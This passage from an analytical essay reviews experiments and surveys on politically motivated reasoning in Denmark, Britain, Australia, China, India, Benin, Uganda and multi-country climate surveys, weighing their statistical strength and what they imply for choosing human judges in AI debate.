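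The two researchers later ran a version of the study in both Denmark and the United States (Baekgaard, James and colleagues, 2019, *Citizens’ Motivated Reasoning About Public Performance*). The 3,228 Danish participants saw a table of operations with and without complications at two hospitals. The hospital in the top row had more successful operations in total, but only about three for each one with complications, while the one in the bottom row had more than five, so the bottom row was always the right answer. Some participants saw the top row labeled as a public hospital and the bottom row as a private one, while others saw only the labels A and B.

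The researchers sorted Danes by their answers to three questions about whether the public or the private sector provides services better, rather than by party, because Danish parties do not divide neatly into two camps. Among Danes who favored the public sector, the real labels lowered accuracy by almost 6 points compared with the labels A and B. The loss was 10 to 12 points among those who had first answered questions about politics or their own health needs. The real labels made little difference to Danes who favored the private sector.

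The 1,051 Americans saw a similar table comparing a health insurance plan under the Affordable Care Act with an employer's plan. The employer's plan was always better. Labels lowered Democrats' accuracy by about 12 points and hardly affected Republicans. The study took place in March 2017, while Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal the Act.

The private option was the right answer in every table, so opponents of public services never faced an unwelcome result, and the data can't show whether they are biased too. The topics and the way researchers sorted people also differed between Denmark and the United States, so the 6 points for Danes and 12 for Americans don't show that Danes are half as biased. Danes also broadly agree that health care is a universal right, while Americans were divided over their health care law at the time.

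The Danish effect was weaker than in the original 2016 study. Without any preliminary questions, the link between favoring the public sector and misreading the table was a little over a third as strong, and only marginally significant. Other evidence supports the original finding. Brogaard, Madsen and Petersen (2024), in *Interpreting performance information*, extended the design to public, non-profit and for-profit providers in two services, one of them nursing homes. FORRT's catalog of replications lists their study as a successful replication in its entry *Interpreting Performance Information*.

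A preference for public services is an attitude about how to run a country and need not involve loyalty to a group. Baekgaard and colleagues suggest that it may be linked to identities formed through experience with the public or private sector. They did not test this link, so the Danish studies are stronger evidence that attitudes distort how people read a table than that group loyalty does.

Experience with political evidence does not seem to protect people from bias. *Role of evidence in politics* tested 954 Danish politicians and found that more evidence strengthened the influence of their prior attitudes, the opposite of what was expected. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, a study of elder care and schools, found that Danish local politicians were harder to debias than the citizens they represent. Recruiting politically experienced judges for AI debates might therefore increase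 bias, although these politicians were judging services they were responsible for and had more at stake than a hired judge would.

### Accepting the facts and shifting the blame

All of these experiments test for bias in how people read a factual result. People who read the result correctly can still avoid its political implications by changing their minds about who deserves credit or blame for it.

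*How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) reports four randomized experiments in Denmark and the United States. Participants read good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of the government and of the opposition changed their view of the economy in the same direction, even when the news was awkward for their own party, but they disagreed about who was responsible. Government supporters credited the government when the news was good and blamed something else when it was bad. Opposition supporters did the reverse.

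Bisgaard's dissertation, *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), gives more detail about what appear to be the same experiments. Three were in Denmark, with 796, 653 and 499 people, and one was in the United States, with 1,310. The news consisted of invented newspaper articles about gross domestic product. Asking people whether the government is responsible might itself prompt them to defend their side, so some experiments let them explain the state of the economy in their own words. Government supporters still tended to bring up other causes when the news was bad and to credit the government when it was good.

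The American participants also rated arguments, including one that President Obama was responsible for the economy because a president can easily increase or decrease government spending. Democrats rated this same argument much higher after reading that the economy was doing well than after reading that it was doing badly, and Republicans did the reverse.

A test that scores only factual answers will miss partisan bias in how people assign blame. Suppose an experimenter shows Danes an article reporting that the economy shrank, then asks them whether it grew or shrank. Government and opposition supporters both answer correctly 90% of the time. They do just as well when the article reports growth, so the congeniality effect is zero. Yet opposition supporters may blame the government for the recession while government supporters blame the world economy. The experimenter cannot score those judgments,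 because nobody knows exactly how responsible a government is for a recession. To detect the bias, the experimenter has to vary the news at random and see whether each side's rating of the same argument changes with it, as Bisgaard did.

Judges in an AI debate do much the same thing as the Americans who rated arguments. When the question has a known answer, judges who overrate arguments they like will sometimes pick the wrong side, and the experimenter can count those errors. The experimenter can't do this for questions about responsibility or policy, because they have no known answer to check the verdict against.

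Bisgaard argues that the ratings show people defending their party and not just applying what they already believed. This is plausible but not certain, because prior belief could account for some of the change in the ratings. It would be consistent for a Democrat who thought Obama spent money wisely to see spending as a better explanation for growth than for a slump.

Another part of the dissertation, by Bisgaard and Slothuus, gives better evidence that party loyalty matters in Denmark. Until May 2010, the center-right government had not presented the public budget deficit as a problem, and its supporters were less worried about it than opposition supporters were. The government then proposed spending cuts and began to describe the deficit as the chief problem to fix. A survey of the same people before and after the change found that government supporters became more worried, until the gap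 between the two sides had disappeared. An experiment that randomly assigned party messages to 417 Danes found the same pattern. Danes with a party thus took some of their factual beliefs from it, even in a multiparty system.

People also shift the blame only up to a point. Tromborg (2022), in *Can responsibility attributions be sensible in the presence of partisan‐motivated reasoning?*, surveyed 1,790 people in Denmark and 1,987 in Britain in February 2019 and asked how responsible each party was for the economy. Earlier studies had compared the government's responsibility with that of outside causes such as banks or the world economy, but Tromborg compared it with the opposition's, since voters can only choose between parties. Party loyalty affected the answers in both countries. Government supporters and independents still held the governing parties more responsible than the opposition,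 on average, whether they thought the economy was doing well or badly. Opposition supporters were less consistent, and those in Britain who thought the economy had improved a lot gave their own party more credit than the party in power.

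## Britain and Australia: the American design with local topics

Party hostility is about as strong in Britain and Australia as in the United States, so if it produces the congeniality effect, the effect should be about as large in all three countries. Researchers can also use the American materials in Britain and Australia almost unchanged. They have mainly had to replace gun control, which is much less controversial outside the United States, and have mostly chosen immigration or climate policy instead.

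### Immigration and radicalization in Britain

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The "Western European" sample was mostly British. The researchers accepted people registered as British or Dutch. Of the participants, 68% were British, 2% were Dutch and 28% gave no nationality.

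Each person saw one of four tables containing the original American numbers, two about the skin cream and two about a stricter entrance policy for recent immigrants at risk of radicalization. One group of border officers had applied the policy and another had not, and these tables counted how many immigrants in each group had become more or less radical.

Connor and colleagues sorted people with two cultural worldview scales that Kahan had developed in the United States. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. People score as hierarchical if they agree, for example, that criminals and welfare cheats have it easy at the average citizen's expense. The other runs from individualism to collectivism (also called communitarianism). People score as individualist if they agree, for example, that those who succeed in business may enjoy their wealth as they like. The researchers thought a single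 left–right scale would mix up these two kinds of disagreement.

The congeniality effect appeared on both scales. Egalitarians and collectivists generally read the tables better and were somewhat more numerate. But they did worse when the table showed that the strict policy had reduced radicalization, while hierarchical and individualist people did better. A rough conversion of the hierarchy result gives a congeniality effect of 16 percentage points (with a margin of error of around 15) for people one standard deviation from the average, after subtracting any similar gap on the skin cream problem. In the original American study, the comparable effect was 25 points for less numerate people and 45 for more numerate ones.

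This is fairly weak evidence. If worldview made no difference, results at least this strong would turn up about 3% of the time on the hierarchy scale and 4% on the individualism scale. The two results also aren't independent, because they come from the same people's answers to the same tables.

The study found no sign of motivated numeracy. The test for it is a four-way interaction, meaning an effect that depends jointly on the topic, the result in the table, the reader's worldview and the reader's numeracy. This interaction was far from statistically significant on either scale (p = 0.72 and 0.87). On the hierarchy scale, by the same rough conversion, each standard deviation of numeracy added an estimated 2 points to the congeniality effect, give or take 10.

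That range is wide because the sample was too small for the question. Connor and colleagues had planned to test 1,600 people but ran out of money. Their later simulations showed that a sample of 746 could reliably detect an interaction only if it improved the statistical model's fit by at least 0.0083, on a measure where 1 would be a perfect fit. The congeniality effect had improved the fit by only 0.004 or 0.005. Motivated numeracy would therefore have shown up reliably only if its effect was larger than that of the bias it was supposed to amplify. The numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it did not separate the best reasoners very well. The null result is more believable, though, because Stagnaro and colleagues found the same thing in an American sample three times as large.

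The study is harder to interpret because all participants had to spend about ten minutes reading about medical research or immigration policy before seeing the table. Some searched online however they liked, and others used rbutr, a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. The researchers hoped the reading would reduce bias, but without a control group that skipped it, they could not tell whether it did. If the reading helped numerate people most, it could have hidden motivated numeracy. Participants were right 43% of the time, close to the 41% in the original American study, which suggests that the reading had little effect. But accuracy and bias can change separately, as they did when Strömbäck and colleagues put Swedes under time pressure.

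Rbutr is somewhat relevant to AI debate because its users see an argument next to a reply. Rbutr users read the tables no more accurately than people who searched on their own. I would not count this result against debate, because the rebuttals were about immigration or medicine in general and did not point out mistakes in reading the table. Several participants also said the site was hard to use or broke down.

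Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", despite the null result on numeracy. They use the phrase to mean the congeniality effect on a numerical task, and treat greater polarization among numerate people as a separate finding. Anyone counting successful replications from abstracts could easily misclassify this study. They also write in their discussion that the more numerate participants did slightly better than chance, although these participants were right only 46% of the time.

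### Coal, carbon and two kinds of voter

The main claim that motivated numeracy itself appears outside the United States comes from Nurse and Grant, who tested 504 Australians shortly before the 2019 federal election. Connor and colleagues list the study as a successful conceptual replication, meaning that it repeated the design with a different topic and population. Half the participants planned to vote for the Greens, a left-wing environmentalist party, and half for One Nation, a right-wing nationalist party. The political table was about whether closing coal-fired power stations would cut local carbon dioxide emissions by 30% or more.

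Grant describes the results in The Canberra Times' *We asked people to do climate change maths*. Participants read the skin cream table correctly 48% of the time. Only 27% of One Nation voters correctly read a climate table showing that emissions would fall significantly, and 37% of Greens voters correctly read one showing that they would not. These scores are 21 and 11 points lower than the skin cream score, but the differences are not congeniality effects, which would require comparing an unwelcome climate table with a welcome one.

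More numerate voters were also more divided. In Grant's example, among people who scored seven out of nine on numeracy and saw the table in which emissions fell, One Nation supporters were only 5% as likely as Greens supporters to answer correctly. Taken literally, that means at most one in twenty of those One Nation supporters got it right, which would be far worse than One Nation voters as a whole. The figure may be an odds ratio, which would imply a large but less extreme difference.

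There are several reasons to doubt the numeracy result. Nurse and Grant cite an estimate that a replication needs at least 1,036 people to have a 95% chance of detecting the original pattern, and they had about half that. If each person saw one of four tables, there were about 63 voters from each party per table, and far fewer at each numeracy score. They also chose among statistical models using a criterion that tends to select more complicated models than the main alternative does, and including motivated numeracy makes a model more complicated.

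The skin cream results were odd too, because One Nation voters seemed to be biased about the version of the table in which the rash decreased. Nurse and Grant thought this might be a fluke, or that skin cream might not be politically neutral for some Australians. They used only the other version in the rest of their analysis because its results were more like those in earlier studies. They disclosed this choice, and it was perhaps reasonable, but choosing a control group by its results makes the contrast with the political topic look clearer than it was. Highly authoritarian Britons showed a similar unexplained gap on skin cream in one of Gustafsson and colleagues' experiments.

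Even if the result is right, it describes supporters of two minor parties, the Greens and One Nation. Most Australians vote for Labor or the Liberal–National Coalition, and climate policy may matter less to their political identity. Comparing the two groups is a good way to test whether the effect exists in Australia, but it will overstate its size in the general public.

A larger pair of British experiments on climate policy found much less bias. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, tested 556 and then 1,198 UK residents. Each person read two tables, one showing that carbon dioxide emissions had fallen because of stricter rules and one showing that they had increased because of them. The researchers had first asked participants whether governments should enforce such rules, and tried to recruit similar numbers of people at each level of support.

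People leaned towards the reading that suited their attitude, but only slightly. Attitude and bias correlated at 0.09 in one experiment and 0.11 in the other. In the terms used for Connor and colleagues' study, that is a congeniality effect of only 4 or 5 points for people one standard deviation from the average. Seeing two opposite results in a row might have made people more careful, but the topic probably matters more, since the same design had produced a correlation of 0.34 in an earlier study on mask mandates.

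As with the American gun ban, an inclination that both sides shared had a larger effect. Here, people tended to conclude that the rules backfired. In the bigger experiment, 57% of participants answered correctly when the data showed that the rules backfired, compared with 44% when the data showed that they worked. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that this is because participants had heard many arguments that local rules can't do much about a global problem.

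Numeracy helped people tell the two tables apart, and there was no sign in the larger experiment that it strengthened the link between attitude and bias. Left–right position did not predict bias in either experiment, as expected if prior attitudes caused the whole effect. Position correlated with attitude to the rules at about 0.3, so its correlation with bias would be only about 0.03 (0.3 × 0.11), too weak to detect even with 1,198 people. The lack of a left–right effect does not rule out group loyalty, since the relevant group may not have been the left or the right. But Britons can evidently misread a climate table in line with their opinions without their errors splitting along left–right lines.

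### One climate study, read in England and the United States

British and American results are hard to compare when the topics differ. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in the summer of 2011 by giving 1,431 Americans and 1,398 people in England the same material to read and the same questions, with only small changes of wording. Their study, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, began as a working paper and became a journal article in 2015.

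All participants read an excerpt from a made-up scientific article that the researchers had assembled from real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so the planned limits on emissions would not prevent disaster. Participants then rated how convincing the study was, whether its authors were biased, and whether computer models like theirs were reliable.

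Before that, each person had read one of three news stories. One was about who should pay for traffic lights. In another, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In the third, they called for research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the environment to counteract climate change, for example by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to resist evidence when it seemed to justify restricting industry and to accept it more easily when the proposed solution was a new technology.

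The table gives the gap between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists in how valid they thought the study was. The figures are in standard deviations, calculated from the researchers' statistical model for people one standard deviation from their country's average on both worldview scales.

| News story read first | United States | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic lights | 2.1 | 0.8 |
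| Stricter emission limits | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Geoengineering | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The English sample divided along the same lines as the American one, but the gap was less than half as wide. The average verdict was almost the same in both countries. Replacing American judges with English ones would hardly have changed how convincing the study seemed on average, but the judges would have disagreed much less.

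Noisier measurement explains little of the difference. English respondents were less consistent than Americans from one worldview question to the next, which would shrink the English gap by something like 7%. The researchers also standardized the scales within each country, so a "hierarchical individualist" in England is someone who is hierarchical and individualist compared with other English people. If the English vary less in these values than Americans do, part of the narrower gap reflects smaller differences in outlook.

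Party hostility is not a good explanation either, because Britain and the United States have similar levels of it. A simpler explanation is that Americans already disagreed more about climate change. Among people who had read about traffic lights, the gap in concern about climate risks was about 2.4 standard deviations in the United States and 1.0 in England, so the English gap was about 40% of the American one. The ratio was about the same for the gap in views of the study. People in the two countries may have adjusted their view of the study to their existing opinions to a similar degree, with Americans starting further apart. Participants answered the climate-risk questions after reading the study, so their answers are an imperfect record of what they thought beforehand.

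All participants read the same evidence, and nobody could check whether a rating was correct. The experiment therefore measures polarization, not a congeniality effect, and some of that polarization may be sensible reliance on prior belief.

The news stories give some evidence of bias beyond prior belief, since the researchers assigned them at random. The gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was narrower after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits, because the former rated the study higher and the latter rated it lower. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story did not reflect mainstream scientific opinion. That is a problem for using such stories to inform the public, but not for the comparison between countries, because the English and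 American participants read the same stories.

### Leave and Remain

In June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and many people came to identify as Leavers or Remainers. These identities cut across the existing parties and were only a few years old when researchers studied them, so they offer a test of how quickly a new division can affect people's factual beliefs.

*A tale of two peoples* (Sorace and Hobolt, 2020) followed a panel of British voters from 2014 to 2018. Before the referendum, future Leavers and Remainers had very similar views of how the economy was doing. Their views began to diverge immediately after the vote, even though Britain had not yet left and little had changed. Differences in party loyalty, education or income did not explain the shift.

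In July 2018 the researchers added an experiment with the polling company YouGov, asking people to guess where Britain's economic growth ranked among 34 developed countries. According to the London School of Economics, where Hobolt works, Leavers put Britain 15th on average and Remainers put it 18th. The gap was larger among people the researchers had first reminded of the referendum.

A reminder of the referendum gives people no information about Britain's growth rate, so if it widens the gap between the two sides, differences in what they know about the economy can't fully explain that gap. This supports the identity claim and suggests that an identity can affect factual judgments within about two years of forming. It is less clear that the reminder changed what people believed, because some may have given answers that favored their side more than their actual beliefs did. The experiment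 also didn't give people any evidence to interpret, so it can't show that Leavers and Remainers would misread a table.

Before the referendum, Leavers and Remainers had very different perceptions of the level of immigration. Afterwards, Leavers' perceptions moved closer to those of Remainers, perhaps because Leavers felt that the vote had dealt with the problem. A new political identity therefore does not widen every factual disagreement between the two sides.

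Researchers from the Online Privacy Foundation gave Leave and Remain voters a version of the table task, according to the New Statesman. About 57% read the skin cream numbers correctly, but partisanship could lead voters to misread the same numbers when they were about immigration and crime. This test is closer to the American experiments than the growth question is, but it is weaker evidence about the new identities. The two camps disagreed about immigration before the referendum, so older beliefs could have produced the same mistakes.

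Leavers and Remainers also knew different things about the European Union. *Leave and Remain voters' knowledge of the EU after the referendum* reports a quiz on which the two sides did equally well on average, although Remainers were slightly better at reasoning about probability. Each side did better on the questions whose answers suited it. Because the quiz was not an experiment, it cannot rule out that people remembered the facts their own campaign repeated. Either way, an experimenter who screened British judges for general knowledge of the EU would have found the two groups equally qualified and missed that they were likely to be wrong about different questions.

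## India, Benin and Uganda: religion, ethnicity and new party loyalties

In Sweden, people's left-right position predicted their mistakes less well than their worldview did. In much of Asia and Africa, the main political divide is between religions or ethnic groups and has even less to do with left and right. If any identity that people care about can cause the congeniality effect, the effect should appear there too.

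There is much less evidence from these regions than from the United States and Europe. The best-known experiments from India, Benin and Uganda measure which rumors people believe, how they vote or what they think of public services, and don't use the two-by-two table. Some newer work is even further from the table task because it measures opinions that can't be marked right or wrong. Simunovic, Dorfman and Katzir (2024), in *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform*, found that Israelis' trust in institutions, patriotism and national identity shaped whether they saw the reform as a threat to democracy.

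### A graph about fasting and exams in China

An experiment in China comes closer, because participants had to read a number off a graph. The country's college entrance exam is held each year on June 7 and 8. From 2016 to 2018, those dates fell in Ramadan, when practicing Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. In *When Information Conflicts with Obligations*, Wang, Wang and Ye (2022) compared the exam scores of Hui students, a Muslim minority, and students from the non-Muslim Han majority in the Ningxia region. Hui students scored 16.4 points lower on average between 2011 and 2015, and 29.4 points lower in 2016.

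In May 2018, a month before the exam, the researchers surveyed 533 Hui students at one high school. About half read an article in which respected Muslim clerics explained that students may delay the fast until after the exam. The rest read an article about art. Half the students in each group then saw a graph of the Hui–Han gap and had to report the figure for 2016. The axis showed only its end values, 0 and −40, so they estimated the figure by eye. Those in the more accurate half earned 3 yuan, about the price of breakfast at the school.

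Students who had read about art estimated the gap at 24.4 points on average, 5 points too low. Those who had read the clerics' article came 1.9 points closer to the truth (plus or minus 1.5). Most of the improvement was among students who said they had never broken a fast during high school, but the evidence that they improved more than the others is marginal.

| Average reading of the gap (true value 29.4) | Read about art | Read the clerics' article |
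| --- | --- | --- |
| Never broke a fast | 23.1 | 26.3 |
| Had broken a fast | 25.7 | 26.3 |

Prior belief does not explain this improvement well. Students who did not see the graph guessed that the 2016 gap was 17.9 points, so they expected fasting to do almost no harm. The clerics' article barely changed that guess, but it made the students who saw the graph read it more accurately.

The 5-point error is weaker evidence of bias. Some students read a graph unrelated to Islam, showing the income gap between China and Japan, and underestimated that gap too. Their average error was about 12% of the height of the axis, almost the same as on the fasting graph. Wang and colleagues argue that the consistent underestimate on the fasting graph points to a motive, because inattentive students would have erred in both directions. The similar error on the income graph undermines that argument, but not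 the comparison between the two articles, which the researchers assigned at random. The clerics' article also made no clear difference to how well students read the income graph.

The relevant identity here was religious, but loyalty to other Muslims is hard to distinguish from private worry. A student who felt bound to fast through the most important exam of their life had good reason to hope that fasting was harmless. But more than 80% of the students boarded at the school, so classmates could generally see who was fasting, and breaking the fast could have brought the kind of social penalty that Kahan and colleagues describe.

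### Party and religion in India

India's oldest political division is between Hindus and Muslims, and political scientists have traditionally seen its parties as only loosely ideological. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) appeals to Hindu identity, so party and religion now overlap.

Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested whether training helps people spot false stories. During the 2019 election, interviewers visited 1,224 people in Gaya, a city in the state of Bihar. Two-thirds of them received an hour of training at home on how to check claims, along with a flyer debunking four false stories. The stories favored the BJP in some flyers and hurt it in others. The rest received a flyer about plastic pollution. After voting, everyone judged whether 14 political stories were true or false.

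On average the training made no difference. According to the *Online Appendices for Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, trained people classified 0.01 fewer stories correctly, give or take 0.16. But training helped people who did not support the BJP to classify about 0.36 more stories correctly, while BJP supporters classified about 0.19 fewer correctly. On the six false stories that favored the BJP, non-supporters classified about 0.25 more correctly and supporters about 0.13 fewer. Badrinathan reports this loss among supporters as statistically significant, but it is small, and the difference between the groups is the firmer result.

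The appendices also give enough detail to calculate something like a congeniality effect. Six of the stories were false rumors against the BJP and six were false rumors in its favor.

| Share of false rumors correctly called false | Rumors against the BJP | Rumors favoring the BJP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BJP supporters | 90% | 76% |
| Everyone else | 87% | 77% |

Both groups found rumors against the BJP easier to dismiss. As a result, BJP supporters did 14 points better on the rumors it suited them to reject, while everyone else did 10 points worse on the ones that they had reason to reject. Averaging the two figures gives a congeniality effect of about 2 points, much smaller than the 9.3 points in Stagnaro and colleagues' American study, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Only two of the 14 stories were true, so a person who called everything false would have scored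 12, and many people may have scored well by being suspicious of everything.

The identity was party support, and the outcome was a factual judgment. Prior belief could explain why supporters and others judged rumors differently, since people who already think the government is doing well will find flattering stories about it more plausible. It is a less natural explanation for the effect of the training, which gave supporters no new reason to believe those stories. But Badrinathan could not assign party support at random, and supporters may have differed in other ways, such as in how much they trusted the trainers. The sample was also unusual because participants needed their own smartphone with WhatsApp, and only about one household in five had someone who qualified. As a result, 91% of participants were men, their average age was 27, and 68% supported the BJP.

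Training can work in Bihar, even though the one-hour lesson failed. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, evaluated a four-month school course on health misinformation with about 13,500 students in 583 villages, and found that it made them better at telling true claims from false ones. The course's greater length, younger students and less partisan subject could each explain the difference.

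For *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation* (2025), Chauchard and Badrinathan surveyed 1,600 Hindus from an online panel in 2021 and asked them to classify 12 headlines about COVID-19 conspiracy theories and medical remedies. The least religious people classified about 9 headlines correctly and the most religious about 4.5. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for party, so support for the BJP did not fully explain it.

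This gap is doubtful evidence of identity-protective cognition. Eight of the 12 headlines were false, so someone who believed all 12 would have scored 4, close to the score of the most religious group. That looks more like general credulity than a bias towards one's own side. Prior belief is another strong possible explanation. The religiosity scale included a question about consulting an astrologer before setting a wedding date, and a person who does that may sincerely expect traditional remedies to work. The survey included no Muslims, so the researchers could not check whether another religious group made the opposite mistakes.

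In the study's experiment, participants read an invented WhatsApp conversation in which one user posted a false story and, in most versions, another corrected it. Some corrections were plain, while others quoted Hindu scripture on the importance of truth or the wrongness of slander. Some of the scripture corrections appeared in a chat group with a Hindu or BJP name. For conspiracy theories, the scripture correction reduced errors by about 16% compared with a neutral conversation, and the plain correction had a smaller effect. For medical claims, the scripture correction helped only when the group's name also suggested that fellow Hindus or BJP supporters disapproved of the claim, and even then it did not work significantly better than a plain correction.

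A verse about honesty contains no evidence about a virus, so people's existing beliefs about COVID-19 cannot explain why adding one helped. But the verse may only have reminded them to be careful. If religious identity makes religious corrections persuasive, they should work best on the most religious people. Chauchard and Badrinathan expected this, but the effect did not vary with religiosity. The researchers also aimed to change which claims people were willing to endorse, so some participants may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs.

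### Ethnicity and legislators' records in Benin

Voters in many African countries often support candidates from their own ethnic group. One explanation is that they know little about the candidates and use ethnicity as a clue to who is competent. If so, better information should make them rely less on ethnicity.

Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing or Reinforcing In-Group Preferences?*, tested this during Benin's 2015 legislative elections. Purohit summarizes the study for the research network EGAP in *Examining Ethnicity-Based Voting Under High & Low Information Settings in Benin*. In 30 communes (local administrative areas), the researchers randomly chose which villages would see a video about their legislator's record, including attendance at sessions and committees. About 47 people watched it in each selected village. The researchers then compared official polling station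 results and interviewed 3,419 people before and after the election.

Good news about a legislator raised support only among voters from the legislator's own ethnic group, and bad news lowered it only among voters from other groups. Both patterns appeared in the official results and in the interviews.

A vote differs from a factual judgment because someone can accept that a legislator skipped most sessions and still vote for them, perhaps expecting the legislator to bring money to their area. But if that were the whole explanation, good news should not have mattered to those voters either. The researchers also found that people were less likely to learn and remember bad news about a legislator from their own group. This is closer to the table task because recall can be right or wrong, but it still differs from misreading evidence in plain view. A judge who can reread the transcript of an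 AI debate depends much less on memory.

Prior belief does not easily explain the voting pattern. If voters already think highly of a legislator from their own group, good news should change their minds very little because they expected it, while bad news should surprise them and change their minds more. Beninese voters did the reverse, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for what people had previously thought of the legislator's performance. Prior belief could still matter, since a voter who is confident that a legislator works hard may reasonably distrust a video suggesting otherwise. The researchers could randomize the video but not voters' ethnicity or legislators' records, so areas with hard-working legislators may differ from the rest in ways that also affected the vote.

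Ethnicity may not have the same influence elsewhere in Africa. In a thesis comparing 16 African countries, Primus found that ethnic identity had a robust and stable influence on how people rated their government's performance in only three: Ghana, South Africa and Malawi. People who ran short of basic necessities tended to rate even officeholders of their own party or ethnicity critically. An experimenter who balanced judges by ethnicity in every African country might therefore often balance the wrong characteristic.

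### New party loyalties in Uganda

In *Finding partisanship where we least expect it*, Carlson (2016) concludes that party is a psychologically meaningful identity in Uganda, much as it is in established democracies, and a source of bias. Carlson bases this on how supporters and opponents of Uganda's government perceived public services. Many researchers have instead assumed that party loyalty in Africa's newer democracies is weak, a matter of convenience or a cover for ethnicity.

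In this case the identity is party, and people are judging facts they can often see for themselves. This is a demanding test of the theory, because people should be less likely to be mistaken about a local clinic than about national crime statistics. But disagreement between the two sides is not enough to show bias. A government may provide better services where its supporters live, so both sides could be describing their own surroundings accurately. Bias is a better explanation when people who use the same services describe them differently. Even then, prior beliefs could explain the difference, since someone who considers the government competent may sincerely give it the benefit of the doubt about a clinic they rarely visit.

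Party labels affected Ugandans' choices when the multiparty system was only five years old. Conroy-Krutz, Moehler and Aguilar (2016) gave people mock ballots that either showed or omitted the candidates' parties. People who saw the labels were more likely to choose candidates from their own party, to prefer major-party candidates to independents and to vote for the same party in every race. However, the ballots recorded only votes, and a party label is useful information about what a candidate will do, so voters who relied on it were not necessarily misreading anything.

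## Surveys of many countries on climate change and COVID-19

Most of the experiments so far took place in one or two countries, often with a topic chosen to suit the country. In large surveys, people in dozens of countries answer the same questions, so the topic stays constant. But these surveys measure only what people believe, not how they interpret a particular piece of evidence.

Researchers have used these surveys to test a looser version of motivated numeracy. If people use their reasoning ability to defend their side's beliefs, left and right should disagree most among the best educated. If that ability mainly helps them find out what is true, both sides should move towards the scientific view as education rises.

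### The American pattern

*Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) is the usual American reference point. Drummond and Fischhoff used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of a large, nationally representative survey to study opinions on six scientific topics. Liberals were closer than conservatives to the scientific consensus on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. On each of these topics, the gap was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge, although not on every measure of education or knowledge. Genetically modified food and nanotechnology were also controversial, but liberals and conservatives did not divide over them, even among more educated people.

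The climate result is the least secure of these because it comes from only 141 people. They were also told to assume that climate change was happening and then asked how much it concerned them, which is awkward for anyone who doubts that it is happening.

Drummond and Fischhoff suggest several reasons for the pattern. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe, which is the idea behind motivated numeracy. They may also be more confident than their knowledge justifies, or know better which position their group has taken. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Drummond and Fischhoff warn that the pattern might not hold outside the United States.

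### How far the United States stands out on climate change

In spring 2016, psychologists asked 5,323 people in 25 countries whether climate change was caused mainly by human activity or by natural processes. After excluding 1,291 people who failed an attention check, they had about 160 per country. Participants also placed themselves on a left-right political scale and answered questions from Kahan's two cultural worldview scales.

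The table shows how strongly three of these measures correlated with climate skepticism. The margin of error for a single country is about 0.15.

| | Right-wing position | Hierarchical values | Individualist values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Spain | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Sweden | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
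| India | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average of all 25 countries | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Left–right position therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in climate skepticism among Americans, but a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to less than 1%.

The United States had the highest correlation on all three measures and on two others, liberal–conservative position and belief in conspiracy theories. But Australia came close, and the difference between the two countries on left–right position could be due to chance. In India, people on the right were less skeptical than people on the left.

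The researchers found no significant relationship between a measure of ideology and skepticism in about three-quarters of cases. This result probably understates how divided people are outside the United States. With 160 people, a true correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant only about one time in four, so many of these relationships may be weak but real.

As with refugees, left–right position did not predict Swedes' views well. It correlated only weakly with skepticism, while individualism correlated with skepticism almost as strongly as in the United States.

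Hostility between parties does not explain the ranking either. Gidron, Adams and Horne find that partisans in Spain and Portugal are more hostile to their opponents than American partisans are, yet left–right position correlated only weakly with climate skepticism in both countries (0.13 and 0.08). Strong party loyalty presumably divides people over climate change only if the parties take opposing positions on it. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with identity-protective cognition being common everywhere, since Spaniards might engage in it as much as Americans do, but on the questions that divide Spanish groups.

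### Education in richer and poorer countries

*Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2020) tests whether education divides left and right on climate change in other countries, as it does in the United States. It reanalyzes the 25-country data together with two much larger surveys: the European Social Survey of 2016 (about 35,000 people in 22 countries) and the World Values Survey of 2005–2009 (42,960 people in 45 countries). It compares countries by the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy into a score between 0 and 1.

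In less developed countries, more educated people generally held views closer to the scientific consensus, whatever their politics. In highly developed countries this was also true on the left, but the relationship was weaker on the right.

The World Values Survey results are the easiest to put into plain numbers. Here the researchers compared countries by carbon emissions per person instead of development, and measured how serious people thought climate change was. The table shows how many points higher the most educated people rated its seriousness than the least educated did, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures assume that education and seriousness both run from 0 to 1 in the statistical model, as the size of the coefficients suggests.

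| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries with high emissions per person | +7 | +1 |
| Countries with low emissions per person | +8 | +11 |

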